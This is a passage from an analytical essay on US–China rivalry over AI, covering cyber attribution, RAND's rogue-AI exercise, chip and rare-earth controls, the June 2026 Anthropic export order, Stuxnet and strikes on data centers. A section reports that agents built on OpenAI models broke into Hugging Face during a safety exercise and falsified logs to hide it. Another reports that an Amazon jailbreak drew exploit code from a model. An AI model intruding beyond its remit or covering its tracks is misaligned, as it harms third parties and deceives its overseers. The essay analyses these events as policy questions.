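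China makes similar charges. In September 2022 Chinese investigators accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aviation and military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they called NSA agents and offered a reward for help in catching them. The police said the three had attacked the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games that February, along with energy, transport, water and communications networks in the province.

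China's accusation most similar to the American one about Volt Typhoon came in October 2025. The Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, first through staff members' phones in 2022 and later through the center's internal network. It claimed the Americans had used 42 hacking tools and tried to reach the system that sends precise time to users on the ground. Banks, power grids and phone networks need synchronized clocks, so the ministry presented the operation as preparation for sabotage. The American embassy did not address the details and called China the most active cyber threat to the United States.

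Outsiders cannot check most of the Chinese charges, and the Chinese government had an interest in answering the American reports with its own. The charges are still broadly plausible, since the Snowden documents described an NSA operation inside the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Chinese readers who accept them are relying on the word of intelligence agencies, as are American readers who accept the Volt Typhoon findings.

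### Why the victim cannot tell spying from sabotage

An intruder usually gets in through a flaw in an exposed device, steals an administrator's password and uses it to move between machines while learning the network's layout. Spies and saboteurs both take these steps, and an administrator's password lets either of them copy or delete files and read or change a pump's settings. Lindsay and Gartzke list this overlap among the problems that worried the Pentagon's advisers in 2010. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* adds that because these operations have several stages and purposes, a victim who knows who broke in may still be unable to judge how culpable the intruder is.

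The agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose largely from its targets, and that works only for some victims. Suppose one foreign intruder in ten is preparing sabotage. Suppose also that half of the saboteurs choose a water utility, where there are few secrets, but only one spy in fifty does. If a utility finds an intruder, the chance that it has found a saboteur is then about 74 percent:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

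An AI laboratory attracts both spies and saboteurs because it has secrets to steal and training runs to ruin. If both are equally likely to target it, the choice of target is no evidence of an intruder's purpose, and the chance that the intruder is a saboteur stays at 10 percent. That may be too low to justify a reprisal but too high to ignore.

The danger of an intrusion depends on when it is discovered. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jervis and Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, argues that hacking can relieve pressure in calm times by giving governments a way to hit back without using force. In an acute crisis it may do the opposite, because a side that expects war has a reason to use its access before the other finds and closes it. In a chapter of Chesney, Shires and Smeets's *Cyberspace and Instability*, Ben Buchanan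 and Fiona Cunningham treat gaining such access in advance as an escalation risk in an American–Chinese crisis. An intrusion that a victim would tolerate in calm times could look like the start of an attack if it were discovered in the week China blockaded Taiwan.

Satellite reconnaissance did not have this problem, because a camera in orbit could count missile silos but could not damage them. A state could tolerate being watched, and it even benefited, since a rival that could see how few silos there were had less reason to build more. In the two arms agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, one on missile defenses and one on offensive missiles, each country promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification" and not to impede them by deliberately concealing its weapons. The phrase mainly meant satellites, which both governments avoided naming.

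The part of AI that governments can see from orbit could have similar protection. Satellites can watch a data center being built, and its cooling equipment and power lines give some idea of its size. But satellites can't see a new algorithm, which was Arnold's worry about MAIM. A hacker who can read a laboratory's research can often alter it too, so a promise to tolerate hacking for verification would let a rival prepare sabotage. Inspectors who visit with permission could see more than a satellite and do less harm than a hacker, though each side would have to trust that they were not also collecting trade secrets.

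### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Even the identity of an attacker may be in doubt. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise they ran four times with different players, beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players were not told who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

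The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

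The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time. They agreed on some steps that made sense in every case, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. But uncertainty about further attacks inclined them toward more aggressive action, which is worrying when the most likely target might be innocent. In all four runs, they wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI to be set up before any crisis.

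The exercise shows that people familiar with the subject could find the same evidence consistent with both fighting China and cooperating with it. It does not measure how well American agencies would identify a real attacker, because the organizers deliberately withheld the answer. Players also risk nothing by recommending war, and only 17 of the 50 were current or former officials, 11 of them in the last run. Most of the others were analysts at RAND and elsewhere.

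### Intrusions by AI companies' own agents

Rogue agents were a hypothetical culprit when RAND designed the game. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems without their developers intending it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

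This also happened to developers other than OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that AI systems from several laboratories had attacked third parties, and that Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched an attack while testing a model. In one case, a contractor told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation but had left them connected to the internet.

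These were accidents of testing and training, and far less destructive than RAND's scenario, but they still make it harder to assign blame. Suppose an agent from an American laboratory got into a Chinese power company. Investigators in Beijing would trace the traffic to American servers and find a skilled intruder that had erased its tracks, which is what they would expect from the NSA. If the victim were a Chinese AI laboratory, and both governments had adopted MAIM, the intrusion might look like the first act of sabotage.

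The accidents also give governments a new excuse. Before 2026, a state that blamed a hack on a runaway computer program would have sounded absurd. Such a claim can now be true, which makes a false one more believable. A false claim could make the victim's response look unprovoked, as Pakistan's denial made India's response look in May 2025.

Mistaken blame also weakens deterrence. The decision rule assumes that a state runs the risk *p* only when it acts. If Washington blamed Beijing for some intrusions by stray agents, Beijing would carry some of that risk even when it did nothing, so it would gain less by restraining its own hackers.

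### The AI-incident channel

On September 25, 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that they also established a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides were discussing a formal way to communicate about uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). The White House document did not specify which agencies would run the channel, how it would work or what kinds of incident it would be used for.

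Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Chan's threshold would exclude an agent that broke in without doing damage, the kind of intrusion a victim could most easily take for spying. Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot warn a rival about incidents it doesn't know about.

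The channel has a similar purpose to the Cold War hotline, but each government would now be vouching for its companies' software as well as its own forces. A warning is useful only if the other side believes it, and a government that had used "our agent escaped" as a cover story would not be believed the next time. An honest warning that an agent has escaped from a laboratory also reveals roughly what the laboratory can build, which a government may not want to disclose if its rival is watching for a red line. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

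Deliberate intrusions by the two governments seem to be outside the channel's scope. The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking did not cover infrastructure intrusions like Volt Typhoon either. The channel could reduce the chance that Washington or Beijing mistakes an accident for an attack, but it would not address their intrusions into each other's networks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

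Bessent described the plans again on November 10, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, and that the two governments expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. Neither government seems to have said publicly what kind of incident would require it to alert the other.

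## The fight over chip exports and rare earths

While Washington and Beijing were planning a channel for AI accidents, they were also restricting each other's supplies of chips and minerals. Unlike hackers, who can hide behind stolen passwords and hijacked routers, a government that imposes export controls has to let companies know about them for the controls to work. The other government therefore knows who is responsible and can respond within days.

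### What each side can withhold

Training an advanced AI model takes a huge number of calculations, and specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's, do them far faster than ordinary processors. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 of these chips for 90 days. A laboratory with 20,000 would need 450 days, and a rival with 100,000 could train several newer models in that time. Better algorithms can make up some of the difference, as DeepSeek showed, but the rival can use them too. The chip supply is also easy to control. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, points out in the online magazine Persuasion that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

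Rare earths are 17 metallic elements. Neodymium and a few others go into strong magnets for the motors in cars, missiles, disk drives and chipmaking machines. Chipmakers also polish silicon wafers with compounds of cerium, another rare earth. According to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 percent. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, two metals that are not rare earths but are used in some semiconductors.

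A shortage of these minerals would slow the production of new hardware but would not stop a data center that is already running. It would probably hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers before it hurt AI laboratories, so China can use minerals to harm the American economy more easily than to slow American AI.

### From the first chip rules to the truce

On October 7, 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and items for supercomputers. Nvidia responded with slower chips that fell just outside the limits. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tightened the rules to cover them. China responded mildly at first, and during 2023 it began to require export licenses for gallium, germanium and graphite. But in December 2024, a day after the Biden administration expanded its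 controls again, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The fight became much more expensive in April 2025, when President Trump announced global tariffs and China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks some carmakers had to pause production (Jackson, 2025, *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*). Washington restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and then of chip design software. That summer it let companies sell both again while China approved more shipments of magnets. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said publicly that the H20 was part of the bargain over magnets.

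In September 2025 the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Ten days later, on October 9, China announced rare-earth controls that extended to foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

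After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and China suspended its October controls for the same period, as Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025) describes. China left its April licensing requirements in place, which Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) interpreted as a sign that it wanted to keep valuable leverage. The White House also said that China had promised "general licenses", each covering many shipments. Two weeks later, exporters quoted in NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks* said they had seen no change.

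| Period | American step | Chinese step | What either side withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, tightened after a year | Licenses for gallium, germanium and graphite | Nothing at the time |
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chips and equipment | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
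| April–July 2025 | Tariffs, then curbs on the H20 and design software | Licenses for seven rare earths and magnets | Washington lifted the H20 and software curbs. China approved more shipments but kept the licenses |
| September–November 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Rare-earth controls that applied abroad | Each side suspended its new rule for a year |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | Threat of countermeasures | Nothing by the end of the month |

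### Nvidia's H200 and the position in late 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200, part of the Hopper generation, was two generations behind Nvidia's best by late 2026 but still powerful. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips, as cited in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). The newest designs stayed off limits, but American officials had apparently decided that limited sales would slow China's effort to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

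The formal rule followed in January 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would deny such licenses, but the rule had them judge each application separately. Sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales of the chip to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent duty when the chips passed through the country.

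Beijing was less eager to buy than Washington had expected. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that by May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials were reportedly wary because they worried that chips routed through the United States could contain hidden vulnerabilities. This is the clearest sign of a fear of sabotage in the trade dispute.

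Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, without saying why. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had left the previous week. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the US government was investigating whether a woman he had been involved with had helped Chinese intelligence and chip smugglers. Beijing denies having tried to spy on him.

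By then the truce depended on short extensions. On November 9 China prolonged its suspension of the October 2025 controls to January 10, 2027. A week later Washington announced that suppliers would need a license to sell advanced chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Exporters also need licenses for sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that chips will be diverted.

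China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, however, it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to January 27, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports. It still prohibited sales to the American military. On November 30, China announced that exports of advanced humanoid robots would require licenses. Chinese companies make nearly all such robots sold. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called this a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions on foreign robots that July.

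### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to the use of an AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

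The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic complied with the directive but argued that such a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, adds that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in restoring access, and the government never published its side.

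The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Lutnick's department also obtained the company's promise to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Customers around the world regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

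The department probably relied on its power to tell a company privately that it needs a license, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Officials had often used that power to block chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never on this scale. Officials can stop chips at the border, but a foreigner can reach a model through an account, so a control meant for foreigners also shut out Americans.

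The reason for the order remains uncertain. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions an unconfirmed report that officials feared a China-linked group would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos's abilities. If the report is true, rivalry with China led Washington to cut off its allies as well as China. Chinese retaliation does not seem to have played a part in the reversal. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so Beijing had little to complain about, and the order hurt an American company and its customers.

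### Smuggling and the effect on Chinese AI

Chinese companies have found several ways around the chip rules. Some smuggle chips into the country. Others have bought them through foreign subsidiaries. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department clarified that a company with a Chinese parent needs a license wherever it is located (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centers, which American rules largely allowed until November 2026.

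Estimates of smuggling are rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Such cases prove that smuggling happens, but they can't establish its total scale because they include only the smuggling that prosecutors detect.

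A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models which suggest that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. This supports earlier claims by American officials about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But such patterns can identify the type of chip without showing where it was. UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China* relays a report that leading Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips outside China, where renting them could be legal.

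The controls did not stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products at first. According to the Asianet Newsable article, Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, fell from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $5.8 billion in 2022, then rose each year to reach $17.1 billion in 2024, though Chinese companies were often buying weaker chips. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue still fell from 26 to 13 percent between 2021 and 2024 because customers elsewhere bought so much more. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, though its dataset covered only a fraction of them.

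Chinese factories could not quickly fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's founder said the same month that its chips were still a generation behind American ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. When the United States restricted chip rentals in November 2026, Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

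This is good evidence that the controls make computing scarcer, but it doesn't show how much they weaken Chinese models. Epoch's estimate that Chinese models trail by about seven months reflects the combined effects of the controls, smuggling, renting, and distillation, which lets a company use a rival's chips indirectly. The controls may limit how many people can use Chinese models more than they limit how good the best one is, since a company can concentrate its chips on one training run but needs more of them as it adds customers.

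### Retaliation in kind

Economic costs seem to have restrained both governments. Washington allowed H20 sales to resume when it needed magnets, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule when China suspended the October controls. Neither government seems to have softened a trade rule because it feared an attack on its AI projects. In the decision rule, the risk of losing magnets or chips is part of *c*, the direct cost, while the paradox depends on *p* × *D*.

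Suppose a new chip rule is worth 10 to Washington, and there is an even chance that China will respond by cutting off magnets, causing damage of 30 to the United States. The expected damage is 15, so Washington holds back. If new American mines and magnet factories reduce the damage to 12, the expected damage falls to 6 and Washington goes ahead. A threat like MAIM would not change any of these numbers. The timing also suggests that MAIM did not cause the fight, since the chip controls began more than two years before anyone proposed it.

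Economic dependence works here somewhat like a second-strike capability, because each side can still hurt the other after being hit first. But both governments are trying to end their own dependence. The US government has invested in two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. In June 2026 China responded to a Pentagon blacklist of Chinese companies by barring its exporters from sending goods with military uses to those two firms and eight other American ones. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) calls the step largely symbolic and cites experts who thought Beijing had designed it to avoid harming relations. If the United States finds other suppliers and China makes enough of its own chips, the trade fight could get worse even though neither side feels safer at the top level of the rivalry.

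Retaliation in kind has not prevented every new measure, either. Washington restricted chip rentals a week after the truce was extended and on the eve of another meeting between Trump and Xi. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Huang. Domestic politics can therefore lead to a hostile act even when the expected retaliation hasn't changed.

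### The CoCom embargo

Western governments maintained a similar embargo against the Soviet bloc. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted until 1994. It kept lists of goods, including arms, advanced machine tools and, later, computers, that its members agreed not to sell to communist countries.

CoCom began a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, more than a decade before the Soviet Union had a secure second strike. Its members shortened the lists of embargoed goods in 1954 and 1958, and they granted many exceptions during the détente of the 1970s, when the superpowers' arsenals were roughly equal. They tightened the embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The embargo's strictness thus followed political relations. If nuclear stability had encouraged economic warfare, the embargo should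 have become stricter as the Soviet arsenal became more secure.

The Soviet Union also had much less to withhold than China has now. It cut its exports of manganese and chromium to the United States in the late 1940s, but American steelmakers found other suppliers. It gained more by evading the embargo. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly sold it milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, with computer controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. Soviet engineers copied IBM computers for years but remained behind. That suggests the embargo worked, but central planning also held back Soviet computing, and historians struggle to separate the causes, as analysts of Chinese AI do.

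### The fear of permanent inferiority

Chip controls could make a conflict at the top level more likely if they convinced China that it would never catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended export controls largely to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, but American officials have also wanted to stay ahead of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

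Suppose Chinese leaders think permanent American dominance would mean a loss of 1,000 for them, and that sabotaging American data centers would prevent it at a loss of 100. If they see a 5 percent chance of dominance, the expected loss from doing nothing is 50, so they hold back. If a complete chip embargo raised the chance to 15 percent, the expected loss would be 150 and sabotage would look better. Mueller, though skeptical about nuclear weapons, similarly allowed that they might help restrain a power desperately afraid of losing an arms race.

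Japan faced a similar cutoff in 1941. The United States had supplied most of its oil, and when Washington stopped the supply that summer, Japanese leaders calculated that their navy would run out of fuel within about two years. They attacked Pearl Harbor in December. The comparison has limits, since Japan was already fighting a war in China and the United States wanted it to withdraw. Nuclear weapons would also make a similar attack far more dangerous today. That danger may have let Washington impose the chip controls with little fear of war. This is the strongest support for the paradox in this case, but it would be an effect of the existing nuclear stalemate.

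A role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising illustrates the danger. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the team representing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator's ruling does not show how often an embargo would lead to war, and TIME notes that the organizers built their own expectations about AI into the rules.

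A plausible reason for the moderator's ruling is that the less China can buy from TSMC, the less it would lose if a war over Taiwan destroyed the company's factories. That risk gives China a reason for caution as long as it depends on the factories' chips. American rules already stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, but China still needs TSMC's ordinary chips and would suffer greatly from a war in other ways.

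Beijing's handling of the H200 does not suggest panic so far. The 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong were three times the number of AI chips Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025, and a government that expected to lose the race for good within a year or two would probably have let them in. Beijing seems to care more about avoiding dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off, which makes sense only if it expects to compete for many years. That could change if the limits on rented chips take effect before Chinese factories can replace those chips, because Beijing would have fewer ways to keep up in the meantime.

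## Sabotage of AI projects and data centers

Beijing's reported fear of tampered H200 chips was only a suspicion. No case of one state sabotaging another's AI project seems to have become public, so any evidence has to come from attacks on other targets. Foreign governments sabotaged Iran's nuclear program for more than a decade before bombing it, and in 2026 Iranian drones struck commercial data centers.

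### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a Belarusian security company discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had made centrifuges fail at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed it together, though neither government has formally admitted it.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Losing a ninth of the machines for a whole year would reduce output by less than six weeks' production. American officials told the Times that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Both estimates can be right only if the attack also slowed the installation of new machines, perhaps because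 engineers had stopped trusting their equipment. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, doubted the officials' estimate, calculating in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the attacks.

Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with force. In August 2012 a virus erased data on about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and between 2011 and 2013 hackers repeatedly flooded American banks' websites with traffic. American officials blamed Iran for both. But Iran was also under heavy sanctions, and someone had wiped computers at its oil ministry in April 2012, so these attacks were not necessarily revenge for Stuxnet.

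In this episode, a hostile act against a program of the highest importance led only to more hacking, much as in the stability–instability paradox, but nuclear stalemate was not the reason. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the two states attacking it did. They could expect a mild response because Iran was weaker, an advantage neither the United States nor China would have in sabotaging the other.

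### From covert sabotage to open strikes

Sabotage of Iran's nuclear program continued after Stuxnet and became more violent. Israel has not formally admitted most of the acts that officials and journalists attribute to it.

| Date | Act | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Stuxnet damages centrifuges | Replaces them, and probably hacks foreign companies later |
| 2010–12 | Gunmen and bombers kill four nuclear scientists | Attacks on Israeli diplomats abroad, according to Israel |
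| July 2020 | An explosion wrecks a centrifuge workshop at Natanz | Announces a new workshop inside a nearby mountain |
| April 2021 | A blackout damages centrifuges at Natanz | Begins enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | Fires missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar |

Iran's responses to sabotage in 2020 and 2021 made its nuclear program harder to destroy and brought it closer to a weapon. The 2015 nuclear agreement had done more to hold the program back. Under it, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran gradually stopped observing the limits.

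Iran's attempts to protect its nuclear plants also created pressure to attack them. In 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which its main work would move to Fordow, a site inside a mountain that Israeli bombs could not reach. He argued that Israel might have to strike before then. Israel did not, and in June 2025 it needed American bombers to hit Fordow. They dropped 14 of the heaviest American bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz.

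The Pentagon estimated that the 2025 strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by up to two years, while a leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months. The Pentagon's figure is about the same as the highest official estimate of the delay caused by Stuxnet, although the bombing killed many people and set off a 12-day war between Israel and Iran. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so other governments knew less about its program than before.

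MAIM's defenders compare it with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program, but the record of that effort is mixed. Iran still had no bomb in 2025, but the saboteurs had to keep attacking, and two of them eventually resorted to open force. They could do so because Iran could not destroy their cities in return. A government that sabotaged a Chinese or American AI project could not turn to open force nearly as safely if the delay proved too short.

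### The data-center attacks of 2026

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Over the next few days, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from firefighting.

Each of Amazon's cloud regions has at least three separate groups of data centers, so customers can keep working if one group fails. In the Emirates, the attack impaired two of the three. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions, and Amazon advised customers to move their work out of the region. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* says the strikes also knocked American warfighting systems offline, but gives no source.

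AI does not seem to have been the reason for the attack, and no Iranian official is known to have claimed that Amazon was close to building a superintelligence. The Iranian news agency Fars said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what such centers contributed to the enemy's military and intelligence work. The suspicion had some basis. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) points out that Pentagon networks run on the same commercial power and server infrastructure as private industry. David Deptula, a retired American general quoted in Fortune (2026), calls data "a strategic asset" that connects the Pentagon's weapons.

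Other data centers became targets for equally ordinary reasons. The Washington Times (2026) reports a strike early in the war on a data center that processed banking transactions, which its sources described as the main way of paying Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Guards reportedly threatened to hit Stargate UAE, a large AI data center, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. The threat was meant to protect Iran's power stations by putting a valuable site at risk.

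Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, wrote in his chapter of the Perry World House volume on AGI that a war over Taiwan could lead the United States or China to attack the other's AI industry, either to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Data centers will also become more attractive targets as governments depend on them. Federal agencies already depend on AI for daily decisions and emergencies, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

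The Gulf attacks are weak evidence about whether one state would attack another's AI project in peacetime. Iran was already under bombardment, so it had much less to lose by escalating, and nobody can separate an American response to the loss of the data centers from the war already under way. But commercial data centers are no longer an untested target. In South Asia, each strike that ended without disaster made the next one easier to consider, and military planners elsewhere may now view attacks on data centers similarly.

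### Stokes on sabotage and bombing

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security for Joe Biden during the Obama administration, considered what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. His report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, but does not predict that it will arrive. It examines the choices each government would face when both are pursuing AGI, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both do. News coverage missed the distinction between assuming and predicting AGI. TechRadar and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, both reported that Stokes considers AGI inevitable.

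His recommendations are milder than the headlines. He wants Washington to run an exercise testing when and how it might intervene to stop China, develop ways to track how close China is, and open diplomatic channels that include Beijing. He also wants it to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first, although Washington condemns such theft while it is ahead.

Stokes writes that the trailing state could also turn to sabotage, through physical infiltration or hacking. He thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", because governments already tolerate them to some degree below the threshold of war. Missiles and bombs would be the last and most dangerous option, since bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed with each other. He notes that conventional munitions could destroy data centers, so the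 obstacle he sees is escalation.

Stokes's confidence about cyberattacks rests on the method of attack. Beijing and Washington have tolerated a lot of hacking, but most of it took information or established access. A hack that made China lose the race to AGI would do far more damage, and Chinese leaders might respond to the loss rather than to the way it happened. Stuxnet supports Stokes, but Iran had few good ways to retaliate. China has nuclear weapons, a large force of hackers, and apparently access to some American infrastructure.

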